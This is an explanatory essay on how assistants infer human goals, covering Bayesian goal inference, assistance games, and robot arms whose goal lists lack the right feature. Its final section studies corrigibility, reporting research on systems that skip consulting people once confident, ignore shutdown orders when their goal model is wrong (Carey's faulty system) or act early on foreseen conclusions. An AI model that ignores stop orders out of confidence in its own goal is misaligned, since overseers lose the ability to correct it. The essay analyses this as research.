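# Inferring Human Goals That Were Not Listed in Advance

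## How an assistant infers a goal, and what a fixed list of goals assumes

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. Any machine that helps people has to do this, because people rarely state a task in full. Most methods start from a list of possible goals and look for the most likely one, which works as long as the person's goal is on the list.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe a shopper planning a cake with a grocery assistant. The shopper first asks to "buy cake ingredients", then narrows the request to "vanilla cake for 12". After the assistant asks a question, the shopper adds "no dairy" and may later name brands. Each request is ordinary, but a designer would struggle to list every possible request before the conversation started.

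### Goals and beliefs

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which in this example means the contents of the cart. A goal is a condition on states, so it can be treated as the set of states that satisfy it. Ma and colleagues attach a reward to the goal, a number the assistant tries to maximize, which is 1 if the current state is in the set and 0 if it is not. "Vanilla cake for 12" is the set of all carts with enough flour, sugar, eggs, fat and vanilla for twelve people. "No dairy" is the set of all carts without butter, milk or cream. The shopper who wants both needs a cart that is in both sets, and many carts qualify because the shopper hasn't specified details such as the brand of flour.

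This definition is coarse, because a cart that lacks only the vanilla earns 0, the same as an empty cart. Researchers who need finer distinctions use a reward function with more than two values, and a goal is then the special case with only two values.

The assistant cannot see the goal. It holds some candidate goals and a belief, which is a probability for each candidate, adding up to one. When the person does something, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

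P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the same product, summed over all candidates)

P(goal) is how probable the assistant considers a goal before seeing the action. P(action | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal.

Suppose the shopper has asked for a vanilla cake for 12, and the assistant is considering two possible goals, an ordinary cake and a dairy-free one. Most customers want the ordinary cake, so the assistant starts with probabilities of 0.8 for ordinary and 0.2 for dairy-free. The shopper then picks oat milk over cow's milk. Say that someone who wants a dairy-free cake makes that choice with probability 0.88, and someone who wants an ordinary cake with probability 0.12. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of that choice gives 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 for dairy-free and 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 for ordinary, which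 add up to 0.272. The probability of dairy-free is now 0.176 ÷ 0.272, or about 0.65, so it has become the more likely goal. Picking flour would not have changed the probabilities, because both cakes need flour.

### Where the likelihoods come from

The figures 0.88 and 0.12 were assumptions. A working assistant needs a rule that produces such figures for any goal and action. The usual rule is inverse planning, in which the assistant works out what a sensible person with each candidate goal would do, then compares this with what the actual person did.

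The name "inverse planning" comes from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked squares. Partway through, the animation paused and viewers rated how likely each square was as the destination. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, while others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, viewers gave a lower rating to the square that the gap led to. Someone heading for that square would have taken the short cut, so the detour was evidence against it. Inverse planning reproduces this judgment because it scores an action against the alternatives the person passed up.

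People do not always take the best route, and the model has to allow for that. The standard way is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in this form:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) ÷ (sum of exp(β × value) over all options)

Better options are exponentially more likely. Each extra unit of value multiplies an option's odds by e to the power β, which is about 7.4 when β is 2. If the right milk for a cake has value 1 and the wrong milk has value 0, then β = 2 gives the 0.88 and 0.12 of the worked example. Other settings of β, the rationality parameter, lead the same assistant to other conclusions from the same carton:

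| β | P(oat milk), dairy-free goal | P(oat milk), ordinary goal | Belief in dairy-free, starting from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

At β = 0, the modeled person chooses at random, so the assistant learns nothing from their choices. As β grows without limit, only the best options keep any probability, split equally if they tie. In that limit, a single mistake, such as grabbing the wrong carton when shopping for an ordinary cake, would reduce the assistant's belief in the true goal to zero.

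A very high β also has a less obvious drawback. Suppose an ordinary cake comes out equally well with either milk. A perfectly rational shopper takes oat milk half the time when making an ordinary cake and every time when making a dairy-free one. Seeing the shopper take oat milk therefore raises the assistant's belief that the cake is dairy-free from 0.2 to only one third, and increasing β can't raise it further. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) proves that this ceiling holds in general and shows its effect in a block-building task with two possible shapes. If the robot initially assigns a probability above two thirds to the wrong shape, it finishes that shape whichever block the person places. The paper's remedy is a robot that expects people to choose actions partly for what those actions reveal.

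An assistant can infer goals from words in the same way. Jeon and colleagues treat a sentence, a push on a robot's arm or a press of the off switch as a choice from a set of options, and they score a sentence by the behaviour it describes. "No dairy" is therefore the same kind of evidence as the oat milk, but much stronger, since hardly anyone who wants butter would say it.

The model's weak point is its account of error. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, for example by anchoring on the first number they see or by weighing losses more heavily than gains. Lowering β makes an assistant treat every choice as weaker evidence of what a person wants, but it cannot represent a bias in a particular direction, such as a shopper's tendency to buy whatever is discounted. An assistant that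 misses this bias will mistake it for a preference.

### From an uncertain world to an uncertain goal

A belief alone does not determine what the assistant should do. If it assigns a probability of 0.65 to the dairy-free cake, it could start filling the cart, or it could ask. The framework for such decisions is the partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully see. The agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent receives a reward and an observation that is only a clue to the state.

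*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates belief updating with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The robot can recognise its destination, the third square, but the other three look alike. Each move goes in the intended direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each of the first, second and fourth squares. After it moves east and does not see the destination, those beliefs become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in goal inference, but the unknown is a location instead of a goal.

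Two features of this framework carry over to assistants. The belief sums up everything useful in the robot's history, so the robot can choose its next action from the belief alone. The framework also doesn't separate actions that gather information from other actions. Moving east changes the robot's position and also gives it information, and stopping to ask for directions takes time but may save more.

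In an ordinary POMDP, the assistant knows the reward function but is uncertain about the state of the world. The grocery assistant might not know what is in stock, but it would know what it was shopping for. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the goal uncertain instead. Its model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the person observes. The robot knows which values the parameter can take and how probable each was at the start. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's action. The robot tries to maximize the person's reward without adopting the person's desires. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person without wanting any itself.

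Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a planner can turn the game into a POMDP for a single decision-maker, whose hidden states are all the combinations of a world state and a goal. There is then an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal. In principle, this determines when the assistant should ask. If the right cart is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an assistant that shops when it assigns its best guess a probability of 0.65 has an expected reward of 0.65. A question that would reveal the right cart is worth asking if the inconvenience to the shopper is less than 0.35 on the same scale.

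The person also has reason to act differently than they would alone. In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then infer that they care mainly about staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person therefore does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, so that the robot makes 50 of each. Earlier work by Fern and colleagues (2014) had modelled the person as part of the environment, so it could not represent this kind of teaching.

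### What the standard game takes for granted

The standard game assumes that the goal comes from a set the designer fixed in advance and that it stays the same throughout the game. Both assumptions are in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, where the reward parameters are "static" and the robot knows their starting probabilities.

A model can assume a known list of goals without assuming that the person's goal stays the same, and vice versa. One version of Baker and colleagues' model let the dot switch among the same three destination squares along the way, and this version best matched the viewers' judgments in that experiment. A model with one unchanging goal can treat a sudden turn only as noise. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person's preference may differ in every round. Each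 preference still comes from a known set of N, and the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't change it. In the opposite case, a person may pursue one goal throughout, but the observer has no list of possible goals.

The shopper may have wanted a dairy-free vanilla cake all along and taken three sentences to say so. A game with a fixed goal handles that case well, since each sentence narrows the assistant's belief about the goal. Ma and colleagues take the other view, that the goal changed, and cite cognitive science research according to which people construct preferences as they go instead of looking them up. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, likewise call the assumption of static preferences unrealistic. A single conversation often doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which view is right.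 Fixing the list of goals in advance is a problem either way, because the dairy-free cake has to be on the list before any sentence can raise its probability. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero. The probabilities of the listed goals still sum to one, so the assistant can become confident in a wrong goal.

Closed goal sets, which the designer fixes before the interaction starts, vary enormously in size, but researchers still usually test on small ones. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding the true goal within a finite set that contains it, and its four test domains average between 2 and about 20 candidates per problem. The task can be hard for a language model, an AI system trained on text, even when the list is short. When GPT-5.4 saw every action, the true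 goal was among its top-rated candidates in 79% of problems, compared with 99% for a conventional method that counts how many of each goal's necessary steps the agent has completed.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, too many for any computer to list. Earlier games had fewer than 20. The set is still closed, because each goal is an arrangement of blocks on a grid whose dimensions and block types the designers chose beforehand. Even an infinite set can be closed. In the office-supplies example, the parameter can be any number between 0 and 1, so it can represent infinitely many preferences between paperclips and staples, but it can't represent a preference for rubber bands.

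A goal space is open-ended if the assistant can add candidate goals to it during the interaction. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses "open-ended" more broadly, for any set of goals that is large or potentially infinite. The narrower definition distinguishes having a very long list of goals from having no fixed list. The most common way to create an open-ended space is to write goals as sentences. Ma and colleagues have extended the assistance game to sets of goals that grow and shrink.

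No designer has given every English sentence a starting probability, and no assistant can compute a likelihood for each one, even though the set of all English sentences is also fixed in advance. The assistant has to come up with a few sentences worth considering, and "no dairy" can gain probability only after something in the system has proposed it.

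## A robot arm corrected for something it cannot represent

An assistant with a fixed list of goals gets no warning when the right goal is missing. Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with each other, so one of them can get a much higher probability than the others even if all of them explain the evidence badly.

Suppose the grocery assistant is again considering an ordinary cake and a dairy-free cake, this time at 0.5 each, but the shopper wants a gluten-free one. The shopper picks rice flour, which few people baking either listed cake would choose. Say the probability of picking it is 0.02 for someone making the dairy-free cake and 0.005 for someone making the ordinary one. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.01 and 0.0025, so the probability of the dairy-free cake rises to 0.01 / 0.0125 = 0.8. The shopper then picks xanthan gum, a binder that replaces gluten. If the two probabilities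 are the same as for rice flour, the dairy-free cake rises to about 0.94. An assistant acting on this belief will look for dairy-free products and has no reason to avoid wheat.

The sign of trouble was the sum, 0.0125, which is the probability the assistant gave to rice flour before seeing it, averaged over both goals. Bayes' rule divides by this sum, so the belief would still have come out at 80 to 20 if both likelihoods had been a hundred times smaller. Watching for a small sum does not solve the problem, because in a shop with 20,000 products, almost any single purchase is improbable even when the assistant has the goal right.

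Statisticians met this problem before roboticists did. The ratio of the two likelihoods, here 4, is called a Bayes factor, and *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* warns that it measures only relative performance, so the favoured hypothesis may still predict the data very badly. More data can increase confidence in a wrong hypothesis. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied why Bayesian methods give near-certain probabilities to doubtful evolutionary trees. Their simplest case is a fair coin and two wrong models of it, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and one with 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, one of the models, determined by chance, has a probability above 0.99 in about 73% of datasets, and after a million tosses this happens in more than 99%. If the first model is made slightly better, with a 0.42 chance of heads, it wins in the long run, but after 1,000 tosses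 the worse model still has a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets.

When the true hypothesis is missing, the one rated most probable is often at least close to it. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compares models of how neurons connect, and includes a test in which the true model was removed from the set. The probability gathered on one or two models that resembled the missing one, and the models left with zero were almost all among the least similar. A close match is some help to a scientist ranking theories, but it is less useful to a shopper who can't eat gluten and is offered a dairy-free cake made with wheat flour.

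### Three features and a fourth

In a robot, the same error changes how the machine moves. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, worked with an arm that carries a cup of coffee to a table. The arm plans its path by minimizing a cost, which is a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable properties of the path:

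cost = θ₁ × efficiency + θ₂ × distance to table + θ₃ × closeness to laptop

Efficiency is the sum of squared speeds along the path, so fast, roundabout movements score worse. The second feature adds up the distance to the table at every step. The third adds a penalty whenever the arm comes within a set radius of a laptop. The robot has to infer the weights θ from what the person does. Each setting of the weights is a graded candidate goal, meaning it scores paths as better or worse.

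No setting of these three weights can express a person's wish to keep hot coffee away from their body. When the robot cannot represent what the person wants, its goal model is misspecified.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, describes what happens when a person pushes the arm away from herself. The push also happens to bring the arm nearer to the table. The robot has a feature for the table and none for the person, so it concludes that she wants cups carried lower. Keeping a full probability distribution over the weights does not prevent this, because the distribution only compares the hypotheses with one another and doesn't show whether any of them is correct.

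### Using β to test whether any goal fits

Bobu and colleagues propose a remedy in which the robot infers β, the Boltzmann model's rationality parameter, together with the goal. Designers usually fix β in advance. It is 0 for a person who chooses at random.

The grocery example shows why this helps. Suppose the shopper chose from 20 products each time. Someone choosing at random would take rice flour with probability 0.05, which is higher than under either listed goal. The assistant considers two values of β, 0 and the value that produced the likelihoods 0.02 and 0.005, and starts with all four combinations of goal and β equally probable.

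| | Belief in dairy-free, β fixed | Belief in dairy-free, β inferred | Probability that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After rice flour | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| After xanthan gum | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

When the assistant also infers β, it stays nearly undecided between the two cakes but becomes fairly sure that neither explains the shopper's choices. Random choice provides the absolute standard that was missing, because a goal that predicts worse than chance explains nothing, and this standard also accounts for the number of products. Inferring β does little harm when a listed goal fits. If the first item had been one that a dairy-free baker picks half the time, and someone baking the ordinary cake still picked it with probability 0.005, the belief in dairy-free would have risen to 0.91 and the probability of β = 0 would have fallen to 0.17.

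The robot does the same calculation with more candidates. For demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task, Bobu and colleagues used 19 settings of the weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The Boltzmann formula requires a sum over every path the arm could have taken, so they approximated the sum with 1,500 sampled paths. They kept the weight vector at length one because doubling all the weights and halving β would otherwise give exactly the same predictions, making the value of β meaningless.

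The robot raises a flag if, for every setting of the weights, the most probable β is below a threshold. The designer has to calibrate the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations. Depending on the job, the robot can then stop and ask, or disregard the input and carry on. Disregarding the input would be a bad response if it were an order to shut down.

### What twelve people's demonstrations showed

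Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. When they asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. Pooling all 12 also gave the right weights, but two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop, so the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one good demonstration.

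When people were told to keep the cup away from their own body, the robot had no feature that matched this goal. Its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The method was meant to produce this result, and it did so with a single demonstration as well as with all 12 together.

The method failed for some people when the starting position changed. People were still told to protect the body, but some of their paths now also passed well clear of the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high β that the person wanted to protect the laptop. It was again falsely confident, which is the error the system was built to detect. Other people took a short path that ignored the laptop, which gave low β. Pooling the data from all 12 people kept confidence low, with protecting the laptop rated slightly more likely than the alternatives.

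The method can also err in the other direction. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot could represent. That feature adds up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path drops to the tabletop at once and then slides along it, but people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore seemed noisy under the robot's model, and the right weights became clear only when all 12 were combined. A low β may mean that a feature is missing, or that the designer defined an existing one in a way that does not match how people act. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a misspecified set of goals from a misspecified model of how people behave.

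### Estimating β from one push

A robot can analyse demonstrations afterwards, but when someone pushes the arm in mid-task it has to respond at once, and inferring β and the weights together takes too long. Bobu and colleagues' shortcut is to ask how efficiently the push achieved its effect. The robot works out how the push would bend the rest of its path and computes the features of the bent path. It then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. The estimate is

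β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the person's push, a list of turning forces on the joints, and |u|² is its squared size. u* is the smallest push with the same effect on the features, k is the number of components in a push, and λ is the weight on physical effort in the model of the person. The formula gives the β that makes the observed push most probable. The logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant, (k/2) × ln β − βλ(|u|² − |u*|²), and setting its slope with respect to β to zero gives the estimate.

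In a simplified example, a push has two components, down and sideways, so k = 2, and λ = 1. The robot's only feature is height above the table. The sideways part has no effect on height, so u* is the same push without it, and the gap |u|² − |u*|² is the sideways part squared. A push that goes almost straight down, with a sideways part of 0.32, has a gap of about 0.1, and β is 2 ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 10. A push with a sideways part of 2.24 has a gap of about 5, and β is 2 ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.2. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would not have pushed that hard sideways, so the person who made the second push was probably correcting something else.

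To find out what counts as a high or low estimate of β, the researchers recruited 12 more people, who corrected the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. They then computed β with different sets of features for the robot. It was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it did not. The unexplained pushes still noticeably changed the values of the robot's existing features, so a robot that learned from every push would have picked up preferences that nobody had.

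These recordings let the robot convert an estimate of β into a probability that the push concerns something it can represent. The probability enters the learning rule as a factor w between 0 and 1:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

The step size α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose a push reduces the total distance to the table by 2 and α is 0.1. With w = 1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.2, so the robot carries cups lower from then on. With w = 0.1 it rises by 0.02, and with w = 0 the robot keeps its old weights. Earlier methods amount to setting w = 1 for every push. In the full method, w also depends on the size of the feature change and on the new weights, so the robot solves the equation numerically.

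### The user study

Another study with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background, tested the rule in live use. Each participant corrected a robot that used the new rule and a robot that treated every push as fully explained, without knowing how either worked. In two of the four tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the faulty path and the desired path, practised once and then did two recorded rounds with each robot.

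The main measure was regret, the difference between the features of the desired path and those of the path the robot actually took. The new rule significantly lowered regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001) but made no significant difference when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). The weights also moved less during learning under the new rule when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025), with no significant difference when it was present (p = 0.1584). With only 12 people, the study could have missed a small disadvantage, but it found no sign that the new rule's caution slowed learning in the tasks the robot could represent.

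Participants reported less unintended learning under the new rule, such as less need to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the task came out as they wanted (p = 0.35) or whether the robot understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). These results fit the method, which keeps a robot without a feature for the cup's angle from learning something false about the table. On its next run, the robot will still plan to hold the cup at the wrong angle.

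A longer list of goals leaves out fewer of the things people want, but it also makes the remaining omissions harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues describe this as another limit of their method, and perhaps the biggest. With three features, few paths look sensible under any weights, so an odd demonstration stands out. With a much richer set of goals, some setting will fit almost any single demonstration fairly well, and the robot will treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. It then needs a larger and more varied body of input to detect that no one goal explains everything the person does. The experiments covered one simple kind of task with a handful of features, so they do not show how quickly detection gets worse as the list grows.

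### Adding the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the first follow-up, made low β a trigger for learning. When the robot cannot explain a push, it asks the person for "feature traces". The person places the arm where the missing property is strongest, for instance directly above a laptop, and moves it away until the property is gone. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls steadily along each trace. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, yields 741 ordered pairs to learn from. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain.

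This worked better than giving a neural network demonstrations of the whole task and leaving it to find the features itself, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people using a simulator taught features much closer to an expert's than to random ones, with ten traces per feature. But the researchers told participants which feature to teach, and note that a person who wants something as abstract as comfort may not know how to demonstrate it.

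Moving the arm can also leave it unclear which object the person is correcting for. If a cup stands next to the laptop, every trace that leads away from one also leads away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person move the objects while the robot repeats the same motion, so only the moved object can explain the edit. None of the models they tested could separate the laptop from the cup using arm traces, but one could once the laptop had moved. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so it is unknown how well ordinary users would do.

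Other recent methods keep the list of features fixed and ask better questions about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot has a separate β for each feature. If the distance to the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been busy keeping the cup upright. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations focused on it, which improved the learned weights in simulation and with real users. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about which behaviour a person prefers. Both methods assume the list of candidate features already exists, so neither would help with a feature missing from it.

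Language is a more direct way to extend the list. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the person says what is wrong, for example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the current features already cover the complaint, which was β's role for the arm. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes code to compute it. It can then broaden the feature from laptops to all electronics, and it removes features it classifies as irrelevant.

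It helped that the method could broaden and remove features as well as add them. In seven simulated navigation problems, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A comparison method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the problem required only adding, but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden a feature it already had. Twelve people who typed corrections over five rounds also rated the method higher at understanding their intent than both alternatives they tried.

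The researchers in that study chose preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. In the coffee task, a wooden bowl on the table was the object that did not matter. A person who did care about the bowl would depend on the language model to keep a feature that there are good general reasons to remove.

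## A wrong model of the goal and the incentive to obey a shutdown order

An assistant that disregards an order to stop could do much more harm than a robot arm that misses a correction about a coffee cup because it disregards a push it cannot explain. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and some have argued that uncertainty about the goal gives an assistant a reason to be corrigible. The argument depends on the assistant having the right model of what the person might want.

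### Why an uncertain assistant accepts the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Only the person knows what the action is worth to them, and that value may be negative. Switching off is worth 0, and the robot tries to maximize the person's payoff.

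Suppose the grocery assistant has filled a cart and can buy it, cancel, or wait for the shopper's decision. The right cart is worth 10 to the shopper and a wrong one −10, and the assistant is 65% sure that the cart is right. Buying at once has an expected value of 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = 3, and cancelling is worth 0. A shopper who knows what they want will approve a right cart and stop a wrong one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.65 × 10 = 6.5. The assistant gains by waiting because the shopper's decision depends on whether the cart is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

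People make mistakes, which weakens the incentive. If the shopper makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.9 × 6.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 5.5, still more than the 3 from buying at once. But if the assistant is 99% sure of the cart, buying at once is worth 9.8 and waiting only 8.9. With these payoffs, the assistant stops consulting the shopper once its confidence passes 90%, which is how often the shopper decides correctly. That can be the right policy. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch.

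Waiting can also be a poor choice when the assistant knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that can see whether some code is for an old or a new operating system, while only the person knows which system the computer runs. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, but new code crashes the old system. Always waiting earns 1 on average. Running old code at once and waiting only with new code earns 1.75, the best possible result.

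The original proof assumes that the robot's starting belief about the action's value matches the true distribution, so it does not cover a person whose goal the robot considers impossible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave wrong models to future work but warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct".

Learning can make the problem worse. An assistant that keeps observing the shopper will eventually pass 90% confidence and stop waiting, which does little harm if it has learned the true goal. But if the true goal is missing, it can become just as confident in a wrong one. The Arbital wiki entry *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that any starting belief people currently know how to write down would probably lead an advanced AI to the wrong goal. It adds that an AI that can foresee its eventual conclusion may act on it early.

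### Carey's faulty system

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests the argument on systems with a mistake in their code. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original assistance game. In the paper's first game, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and recommends an action. In 10% of systems, a sign error changes the risky action's formula to 2 + 52θ, and these systems treat the wrong formula as correct.

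| System | θ | Share of cases | Value the system would assign to the risky action | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | −50 | −50 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | 54 | −50 |

A correct system learns θ from the recommendation and chooses well. A faulty one takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. This loses 50 when θ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases and so lowers the expected value by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining 95% of cases can add at most 1.9. With the best possible recommendations, the expected value is −1.05.

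Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the system has started on the risky course. This doesn't improve the outcome if the system is free to ignore the order. The order can change a faulty system's belief about θ, but it can't change the decision, because carrying on looks better to the system than shutting down whichever value θ has.

If the designer instead hard-codes the system to shut down when told to, the person can always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. A correct system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This strategy gives up the chance of earning 2 when θ is 0, but it removes the loss of 50. Carey shows that hard-coding is not enough if a faulty system can avoid the shutdown order.

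The negative total depends on the numbers Carey chose. If fewer than about 6% of systems had the fault, the first game would have a positive expected value even without a shutdown button. The faulty system disobeys regardless of how common the fault is.

In Carey's example, both values of θ are on the faulty system's list and the mistake is in the formula that turns θ into a payoff, so no goal is missing from the list. Carey says that "trivial modification" would produce the same problem with an erroneous prior, meaning wrong starting probabilities, but does not work through that version. If a system has the correct formula but gives θ = 1 a starting probability of zero, it expects 2 from the risky action, treats every order to the contrary as a human error, and loses 50 whenever θ is 1. An assistant is in the same position when its list leaves out what the person wants.

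### Whether more candidate goals would help

Carey concludes that a corrigible system of this kind would have to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter". No system can reason over every possible world and set of values, so it would need shortcuts that are free of serious mistakes. An open-ended goal space might seem to supply this uncertainty, and Ma and colleagues say that their open-ended framework supports "corrigible" agents.

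*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence for this from simulations. The simulated robot receives an order at every step, uses the orders to infer how much the person cares about various features, and takes the action its estimate favours. When its model left out features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that followed every order. When its model included irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct set, and it still outperformed the robot that followed every order.

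The robot can follow an order only if some setting of its weights makes the ordered action the best one. Suppose three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the robot's features. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot will not follow an order to take it. It could follow the order if it had a third feature on which the middle action scores higher than the others. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

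Their simulations, though, added the extra features to a set that already contained everything the person cared about. An assistant that generates candidate goals may miss something the person cares about, and it gives no weight to a goal it never proposes, however many others it adds.

The grocery example shows what a new candidate has to do. Suppose the assistant has filled the cart for a dairy-free cake made with wheat flour, which would also satisfy someone who wanted an ordinary cake. The shopper says "stop". Under both listed goals the cart is worth 10, so the assistant can only treat the order as one of the shopper's 10% of mistakes. Now add a gluten-free goal, under which the cart is worth −10:

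| Probability of gluten-free before "stop" | After "stop" | Expected value of buying | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Buys |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 3.6 | Buys |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | −3.8 | Stops |

The goal must be proposed, and its probability must exceed the shopper's error rate of 0.1. That threshold would be lower if a wrong cart did more harm than a right one did good.

The new candidate does not have to be the true goal for the assistant to stop. The assistant would still have stopped if it had instead given a probability of 0.20 to the shopper wanting a cheaper cart. The proposal step can therefore be less accurate when the assistant only has to obey an order to stop than when it has to buy the right ingredients. A designer could even include a permanent candidate meaning "something else", but choosing its probability would be difficult. If the probability is too low, the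 assistant ignores the order, and if it is too high, the assistant keeps asking for approval it doesn't need. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value to the person, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Ma and colleagues do not test the claim about corrigibility directly. They score the conversation, the actions and the final result, among other things, but not specifically whether the assistant stops when told to. Their method also passes the conversation to the language model that chooses the next action, so that model might obey "stop" even if no candidate goal explained the instruction. Its obedience would then come from how it responds to instructions, not from uncertainty about the goal.

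### Checking the model before trusting it

Milli and colleagues propose that the robot test its model before acting on it. For an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, the robot obeys every order and also works out what it would have done if that order had been the first it ever received. They proved that a robot which picks the weights that make the order most probable, and limits the size of those weights, will follow any first order that some weights can explain. Frequent disagreement between the orders and what the robot would have done is therefore a sign of missing features, much as a low β was for the robot arm. If the robot finds such disagreement, it keeps obeying every order. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

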